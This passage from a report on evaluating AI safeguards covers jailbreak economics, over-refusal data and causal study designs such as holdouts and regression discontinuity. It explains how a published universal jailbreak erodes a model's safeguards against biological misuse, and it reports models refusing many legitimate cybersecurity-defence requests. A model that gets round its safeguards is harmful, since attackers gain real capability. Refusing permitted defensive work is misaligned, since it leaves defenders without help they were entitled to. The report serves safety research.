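Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker must spend two hours getting past a model's safeguards for every hour of useful work. In 300 hours, the attacker can then do only what would take 100 hours with an unprotected model.

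| Hours the person will spend | People per year | Chance of success, no model | Chance, unprotected model | Chance, protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 300 | 20 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 900 | 10 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| **Expected attacks in 1,000 years** | | **4** | **67** | **12** |

Over 1,000 years, the safeguards prevent 55 attacks, but releasing the protected model still adds 8 compared with having no model. The developer multiplies the added attacks by the expected damage per attack and compares the result with its limit.

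The weakest assumption is that attempts are independent, meaning that everyone has to find their own way past the safeguards. If one person publishes a universal jailbreak, the others can skip most of the extra hours, and the protected model becomes nearly as dangerous as the unprotected one. In the example, the expected number of attacks would rise from 12 towards 67. Red-team hours measure how long the first person takes to succeed, but later users may need almost no time. Since the UK institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, developers should expect someone to publish one.

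Clymer and colleagues propose continuing to test after release. The red team would also look for jailbreaks that others have published or are selling, and the developer would have to fix the problem or restrict access within a month. In a simulation with illustrative inputs, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because an attack takes a long time to prepare. The plan fails if the developer doesn't notice the jailbreak, or if the harm requires only a few answers and a few days.

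The researchers acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious inputs. One assumption is that a model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Hong's trial gives some reason to doubt this, since people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. If novices lack practical skill, making them search longer for answers may change their chances less than the method predicts.

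### What refusals cost legitimate users

The final version of Anthropic's filter refuses 0.05% of traffic, or one request in 2,000. The refusals probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles the forbidden subject, so the rate for them could be much higher. In a hypothetical case where one request in 500 came from a scientist in a sensitive field, and all the refusals fell on those scientists, the filter would refuse a quarter of their requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that the low-compute check they use as a first stage flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other filters did.

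The best measurement of this problem comes from computer security, where defenders have to study the attacks criminals use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale, analysed 2,390 real interactions between language models and students at a US competition. The students were defending live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose.

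The models refused 12.2% of the requests outright, according to Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*. The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Defensive task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

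The models refused requests containing words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. When the researchers removed statements that the work was authorised, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have treated a claim of permission as a sign that the request was dangerous.

These figures describe how models respond to cybersecurity requests, and a biological filter could perform much better or worse. The study also did not measure how often students reworded a refused question, which takes a minute, or gave up, which could mean losing control of a server. The researchers warn that the problem could be worse for AI agents that defend systems on their own, since they may be unable to reword a refused request.

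Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter attackers better than refusals, because people who are refused know to look elsewhere. Giving wrong answers would also make false alarms more dangerous. A virologist with a legitimate request may use a convincing false answer in an experiment, whereas after a refusal they would know to consult a colleague.

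## Study designs that could establish counterfactual impact

Scams, bad medical advice and invented citations are far more common than biological attacks, so researchers can study them more directly by comparing outcomes for people with and without a safeguard, though it is hard to make that comparison fair.

### Giving a safeguard to some users later

Suppose a company has built a warning that appears when a chatbot user seems about to send money to a scammer. In a randomised holdout, the company randomly selects 10% of users to get the warning three months after everyone else. It compares how much money people in the two groups lose to fraud during those months. To do this, it must record who is in each group and measure fraud losses the same way for both.

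Because chance decides who waits, the main remaining assumption is that the warning affects only the people who see it.

Technology companies already have the systems to run randomized experiments. Platforms usually A/B test a feature before deciding whether to launch it, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update compared users' ratings and patterns of use, but the company could also have asked both groups a week later whether they had acted on the model's advice and regretted it.

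Withholding a safeguard can be wrong, however. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, say that randomising moderation on a social network is difficult because posts that stay up may hurt other people and malicious users could exploit the experiment. Withholding a safeguard is hardest to justify when the harm is severe and the safeguard probably works. For example, no company should run an experiment that withholds a helpline number from someone who describes a suicide plan.

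The objection to making some users wait for a safeguard is weaker when nobody knows whether it helps, because those who wait may be better off. Showing a hotline number after every question about ADHD is a plausible example of such a safeguard. Companies also tend to release features gradually for technical reasons, and choosing the order at random need not add to the delay. An independent board can check results during the study and end the wait early if one group is clearly doing worse.

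A trial can compare two versions of a safeguard so that no participant goes without one, as in the UK government's trial of brief and detailed safety prompts. A chatbot could give half of its distressed users a helpline number and the other half the number plus an offer to help them write to a friend. But this design estimates only the difference between the versions. That difference would be zero if both prevented the same large number of injuries, and also if neither prevented any.

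Researchers can run a randomised trial without the chatbot maker's involvement if they supply the safeguard themselves. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool that warns people when a chatbot's reply seems overconfident, flattering or manipulative, and reports a field study of it with 45 chatbot users. Researchers could switch on a tool like this for a random half of volunteers. A sample of 45 is large enough to show whether anyone notices the warnings, but far too small to measure rates of injury.

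### Comparing regions during a staggered rollout

A company that won't randomise individuals may still launch a safeguard in one place before another. Difference-in-differences compares the change in the place that has the safeguard with the change over the same period in a place that is still waiting:

effect = (after − before, with the safeguard) − (after − before, still waiting)

In this invented example, a chatbot company introduces crisis protections for teenagers in one region only.

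| Hospital-treated self-harm injuries per 100,000 teenagers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the protections | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| Region still waiting | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Difference | 10 | 8 | **−2** |

If the first region would otherwise have had the same increase as the second, its injury rate would have reached 56 per 100,000, so the protections prevented 2 injuries per 100,000. Someone who looked only at the first region would miss this effect and conclude that the protections had failed or even done harm, because injuries rose there. Comparing the regions only afterwards would also miss it, because there were more injuries where the protections were in place.

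That "if" is the crucial assumption, which economists call parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the two regions moved together in earlier years, but this cannot prove that they would have continued to. The result also depends on whether "the same increase" means the same number of injuries per 100,000 or the same percentage. Injuries in the second region rose by 6 per 100,000, or 15%. A 15% rise in the first region would have taken it to 57.5, so the protections would have prevented 3.5 injuries per 100,000 instead of 2. Researchers should choose between these measures before they see the data.

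A rollout of this kind began on 20 January 2026, when OpenAI started using software to estimate which ChatGPT users were under 18. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reports that the EU was to follow some weeks later because of regional requirements. That gap is probably too short for a study of self-harm. Hospital records would also dilute any effect, because they include teenagers who never use ChatGPT. If a fifth of teenagers used it and the safeguard cut their injuries by 10%, the regional total would fall by only 2%.

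With only two regions, a local event such as a strike by hospital staff or a celebrity's suicide can be mistaken for an effect of the safeguard. A vendor with many business customers could reduce this problem. For example, if it sells a customer-service chatbot to 60 banks, it could switch on a new filter at ten of them each month, in random order. An event at one bank would then affect the results much less. The analysts should compare each new group with banks that are still waiting, because the effect may still be growing at the banks that got the filter earlier.

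*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes measuring the effect of laws that require human control of automated decisions by using the different dates on which they take effect across jurisdictions. Jurisdictions without the requirement would serve as the comparison for those that have it.

Without a waiting group, it is hard to tell what caused a change. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared reports of self-driving car incidents in the six months before and after 17 events, including fatal crashes and new regulations. Its measure of risk fell by 1.17 standard deviations after the first US federal policy on these cars in 2016 and rose by 1.97 after the second in 2017, but neither change was statistically significant. Even a significant change would have been hard to interpret, because companies often pause their cars after a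 serious crash, so the next six months include both the effects of the crash and the companies' response.

Synthetic control is a related method for cases where no single region or site makes a good comparison. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used it to study the deepfake sites.

### Comparing users on either side of a filter's cut-off

Suppose a filter rates messages for risk of self-harm from 0 to 1 and replaces the chatbot's answer with a crisis message at 0.80 or above. Someone whose message scores 0.81 is probably much like someone whose message scores 0.79, but only the first gets the crisis message. A regression discontinuity design compares people just above the cut-off with people just below it, almost as if they had been randomly assigned.

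Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this method on Facebook, with internal data from Meta, where co-author Cheng worked. They examined 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults wrote between June and August 2022. A filter scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one cut-off from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher cut-off and warned the people who wrote them.

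The study followed each user after their first comment that scored within five percentage points of a cut-off. It did the same for each thread, meaning all the comments under one post. It measured rule-breaking by counting later comments that Facebook hid or deleted.

| What Facebook's deletion changed | Average just below the cut-off | Estimated effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders: rule-breaking comments in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
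| First-time offenders: all comments and posts in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
| Threads of up to 20 comments: later rule-breaking comments | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Threads of up to 20 comments: all later comments | 27.7 | −13.2 |

First-time offenders broke the rules about half as often in the following week, partly because they wrote less. Rule-breaking per comment fell by roughly a quarter. Over 28 days, the effect on how much they wrote was no longer clearly different from zero, but the effect on rule-breaking remained. This is fairly good evidence that deletion changed what people wrote as well as how much.

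Deletion had no clear effect in threads that already had more than 20 comments, and hiding a comment had no clear effect anywhere. The study may underestimate the effect of deletion, because comments just below the deletion cut-off were already hidden, so it compared deletion with hiding rather than with doing nothing.

This outcome is also an imperfect measure of harm. The study relied on Facebook's own systems to identify rule-breaking, so a user who learned to phrase threats in words the filter missed would appear to have reformed. The study did not measure whether people were threatened or attacked less often.

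Cut-offs are rarely perfectly sharp. On Facebook, users could report a comment that scored below the cut-off, and other systems could spare one that scored above it. Researchers correct for this by dividing one jump by another:

effect of the safeguard = jump in the outcome at the cut-off ÷ jump in the share of people who receive the safeguard

In the self-harm example, suppose that 20% of people just below the 0.80 cut-off get a crisis message anyway, because the model writes one itself, and that 90% of people just above it get one. Over the next month, hospitals treat 60 in 10,000 of the first group for self-harm and 53 in 10,000 of the second. The rate of treated self-harm is 7 in 10,000 lower above the cut-off, and the share of people who get the message is 70 percentage points higher. The message therefore prevents 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10 injuries per 10,000 people who receive it only because they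 are above the cut-off. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (2025) calls these people "compliers".

The comparison fails if something else changes at 0.80, such as a review of the person's account. It also fails if people can choose their side of the cut-off, as chatbot users can by rewording a message and trying again. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) examines the general problem that an earlier decision at a cut-off can change a person's later scores. The simplest remedy is to use only each person's first message near the cut-off, as in the Facebook study.

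Even a sound comparison measures the filter's effect only on messages that score near the cut-off. The filter might do much more or much less good on the most alarming messages, which score far above it. The result is most useful to a company deciding whether to move the cut-off slightly.

Comparing users on either side of the cut-off also misses deterrence. Some scammers who know that a chatbot has a strict filter will never ask it for help, so they will not appear in the comparison. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) shows that a policy can be valuable for this reason even when the difference at the cut-off is zero. One way to include this effect is to randomise the cut-off, for example by using 0.75 for some users and 0.85 for others, and to compare these groups with one that has no cut-off. Separating deterrence from the effect of the blocks requires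 further assumptions.

ChatGPT's age prediction might suit this method. If OpenAI applies the teen protections to accounts above a certain score, researchers could compare accounts on either side of that cutoff. The two groups would not stay fully separate, because OpenAI says predictions can change over time and adults can remove the protections by verifying their age. Accounts near the cutoff would also belong mostly to people whose age is hard to predict, so the result might apply to 17- and 19-year-olds but not to 13-year-olds.

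*Quantifying Automation Risk* suggests studying rules that require a person to review automated decisions above a certain risk score or transaction value. For example, if a bank required staff to approve any payment over £10,000 proposed by an AI agent, researchers could compare fraud losses on payments just above and just below that amount. They would first have to check that nobody was splitting large payments to avoid review.

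### Comparing judges with and without AI orders

Many US courts assign each new case to a judge at random. Only some of those judges have a standing order on AI, so chance decides which lawyers and self-represented people face one. Researchers could compare how often filings contain invented citations before judges with and without an order.

Charlotin's database is unsuitable for this comparison because a judge with an AI order is probably more likely to notice a fabrication and write about it. The researchers would instead run every filing through an automatic citation checker and have a person check each flagged citation without knowing which judge had the case. If the checker missed 16% of fabrications in both groups of judges' cases, it would understate both rates by the same proportion, and the ratio between them would still be correct.

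This comparison assumes that the checker catches the same share of errors with and without the order. If an order led lawyers to replace invented cases with misdescribed real ones, and the checker was worse at catching those, the order would seem more effective than it was. Checking a random sample of filings by hand would reveal this.

Assigning cases to judges by lot makes their cases comparable, but the judges themselves may still differ. A judge who issues an AI order may also be stricter about deadlines and quicker to impose sanctions, and lawyers may take more care for those reasons. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring the change after judges issued their orders and subtracting the change over the same period among judges who never issued one. A court could eliminate the problem by randomly choosing which of its judges adopt an order first.

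Lawyers also complicate the comparison because they appear before many judges. A lawyer who starts checking citations to satisfy one judge will probably check them for the others too, which would hide some of the order's effect. Self-represented people usually have only one case, so the comparison should be cleaner for them.

If 2% of filings contained a fabrication, the study would need about 2,300 filings per group to detect a fall to 1%, and more in practice, because filings by the same lawyer or before the same judge resemble one another. Researchers should count each case under the judge first assigned to it, even if another judge takes over later. Otherwise, lawyers' efforts to escape a strict judge could distort the comparison.

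Outsiders could do all of this because most filings are public, although the federal courts charge for many copies. They could also track what happens after a fabricated citation is filed, for example by adding up the hours that opposing lawyers bill while searching for cases that do not exist.

### Running a filter silently

A filter can score every message without blocking any. Engineers often do this before a launch to see how many messages the filter would block and how many of its alarms would be false. This requires a log of the scores and people to check a sample of them, but no comparison group. If the company can also find out what happened to the people whose messages the filter flagged, it learns the base rate of harm among them.

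Running a safeguard silently, so that it flags requests but doesn't block them, cannot show what a block would have changed. As with a replay test, researchers don't learn whether people would have reworded the request, gone to another chatbot, given up or called a helpline.

How people respond to a refusal can matter a great deal. In *SAFE-Teen*, failures to respect limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back, in more than 80% of the chatbots without the teen-aware prompt. A silent filter would not provoke such pushback.

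Simulation can provide part of the missing counterfactual evidence. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes running the same simulated conversation twice from the point where the chatbot first gave a concerning reply, once with that reply unchanged and once with a safer one in its place. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the replacement. Real conversations can't be rerun this way, so the comparison is an unusually direct counterfactual, but it covers only the chatbot's outputs. The Oxford trial found that simulated patients poorly predicted how well real people did with the same models.

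Silent running is also awkward for the company, which lets a conversation continue even though it knows a message looks dangerous. A reasonable compromise is to block the most severe messages as usual and run silently only in the uncertain range.

Scoring messages silently, without blocking them, is most useful in a randomised holdout, where the filter blocks messages for one group and only scores them for the other. The company can then compare only the people the filter flagged in each group.

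| Invented example: people who lose money to a scam | Filter silent | Filter active |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users (1,000 per group) | 100 | 60 |
| All other users (999,000 per group) | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Everyone | 10,090 | 10,050 |

The filter protects 40 people. A comparison of all users would not reveal that effect, because chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 100. If the comparison includes only flagged users, chance would produce a gap as large as 40 only about once in 1,000 experiments. The comparison has to start from each person's first flag, because a block may change what they write afterwards and so how often the filter flags them again.

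### Measuring injuries instead of outputs

Whichever comparison researchers choose, they can learn about injuries only by following people after they close the chatbot.

The cheapest method is to survey users a week after they get an answer, asking whether they acted on it and how it turned out. But people forget, and those who were badly hurt may be the least likely to reply.

Official records avoid both problems. Hospitals record overdoses, poison centres log calls, and banks record how much their customers lose to scams. A chatbot company could send a trusted records office a list of scrambled email addresses, each labelled with the person's group. The office would match them to the health or bank records and return only the totals for each group. This would keep medical histories from the company and conversations from the hospital. People who signed up with a throwaway address couldn't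 be matched, but this should affect both groups equally.

A safeguard can also change whether a harm is recorded. A chatbot that persuades suicidal users to go to hospital will increase hospital visits, and a good scam warning may lead more people to report fraud. Both would look like failures if researchers counted visits or reports. Deaths, serious injuries and money lost are better measures because recording them depends less on whether the person sought help.

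The records should also cover harm caused by the safeguard itself. If a medical filter makes people wait longer to see a doctor, for example, this might show up as more advanced illness at the first appointment.

### Spillover, model updates and preregistration

Comparisons between users are biased when one user's safeguard affects another user. On Facebook, deleting a comment in a short thread led the other participants to post an average of 0.88 fewer rule-breaking comments afterward. An experiment that compared only the people whose comments Facebook deleted with those whose comments it left up would have missed most of that benefit, and might have counted some of it in the wrong group.

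Victims of image tools like Grok may not use the tools themselves. Randomising individual accounts would help little if a blocked teenager could ask a classmate with an unblocked account to make the picture. Researchers could instead randomise whole schools or cities and survey everyone there, including people who have never used the tool. The survey would also capture displacement to other products if it asked about fake images in general, not only those from one company. The study would have to be much larger, because 1,000 pupils in ten schools provide less information than 1,000 unconnected people.

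Models also change during a study. A holdout is fairly robust to this, since an update that reaches both groups on the same day cannot by itself explain a difference between them. But if a new model refuses more requests, the safeguard has fewer harmful responses to prevent, so a six-month result may average a large early effect with a small late one. A regional comparison is more easily confounded, because a company may release the update and the safeguard together in one region.

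Researchers should at least record which version each person used. CHART, a reporting checklist for chatbot studies, includes each model's version and its release or update date, and *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) follows it. Researchers studying a filter should also record each message's score and the cut-off at the time, because retraining the filter will change both. To keep an estimate current, a company could maintain a permanent holdout of 1% of users, replacing them every month so that nobody stays in it long.

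Preregistration means publishing the main outcome, the sample size and the method of analysis before seeing the results. It is especially important here because companies have many outcomes to choose from. Someone who tests 17 unrelated changes at the usual 5% significance level has a 58% chance of finding at least one effect even if none exists. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* corrected for this when it tested its 17 events. In a cut-off study, researchers should also decide in advance how close to the cut-off a score must be to be included, since the width of this band can change the answer. The register should list company experiments before they start, so that outsiders can notice when a result is never published.

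### Who can get the data

Most of these studies depend on information that only the company has.

| Design | What outsiders can do alone | What they need from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised holdout | Test their own add-on or prompt on volunteers | Random assignment of real users |
| Staggered rollout | Compare public health or fraud statistics across regions | Exact launch dates and the number of users in each region |
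| Filter cut-off | Study systems with public scores | Scores, cut-offs and what users did next |
| Judge assignment | The whole study | Nothing |
| Silent running | Score public or donated conversations with their own filter | The company's filter scores and full traffic |

Scores are rarely public, but X publishes the data behind Community Notes, the system in which its users write corrections to posts. A note appears publicly only if its score passes 0.4, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) uses that cut-off to study whether people keep writing notes after their first one appears. No major chatbot company publishes comparable data on its filters.

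The EU has the strongest law on researchers' access to platform data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines, including data for judging whether safeguards work. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists A/B test results and the change logs of moderation systems among the data they can request. It also envisages researchers combining company data with other sources, which could include hospital records if they have a legal basis for using sensitive personal data.

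On 31 August 2026 the EU brought ChatGPT under these rules as a very large search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. National regulators then have 80 working days to send the company a request or explain why they will not, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), so a request based on a January application may not reach OpenAI until about May.

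It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that they apply to the part that retrieves information but not to the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The answer will determine whether researchers can study crisis referrals and teen protections, or only web search.

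Article 40 also gives researchers access only to data that exist. A company can object to a request because it does not have the data, but not simply because the data are commercially valuable. If OpenAI has never tested a safeguard's effect on an outcome such as self-harm, researchers cannot use the law to make it run the experiment. They could still ask for filter scores or launch dates and do a cut-off or regional study themselves.

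A right to data does not guarantee that researchers receive it. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access even to public data. X, where Grok posted its images, submitted a plan for meeting its data access duties, and the Commission accepted the plan in July 2026. X then had six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026).

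Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to create a similar system for online safety research, but the system does not exist yet. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) summarises a taskforce's proposal for an independent body that would stand between platforms and researchers. The taskforce also wants legal protection for researchers who collect public posts automatically, and a standard way for people to donate their own data. Its proposals concern social media, so chatbots might need separate provision.

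The US has no equivalent. Senators have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which is about access to platform data, but state and federal chatbot bills mostly deal with other matters. In *Common Chatbot Provisions*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) sort those bills' requirements into six groups, which include age checks and liability but not researcher access.

A federal bill could indirectly give researchers data for these studies. The People-First Chatbot Act, which two House Democrats introduced in July 2026 (MLex, *US House Democrats Foushee, Casar introduce 'People-First Chatbot Act'*, 2026), would require companies that keep a user's chat log to keep it in a downloadable, machine-readable format (US Congress, 2026). Users could then donate their conversations to researchers and agree to have them matched with their medical records. But donors would be volunteers and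 probably unlike other users. Their logs would include what the chatbot said, but perhaps not whether a filter was triggered or how close a message came to the filter's threshold.
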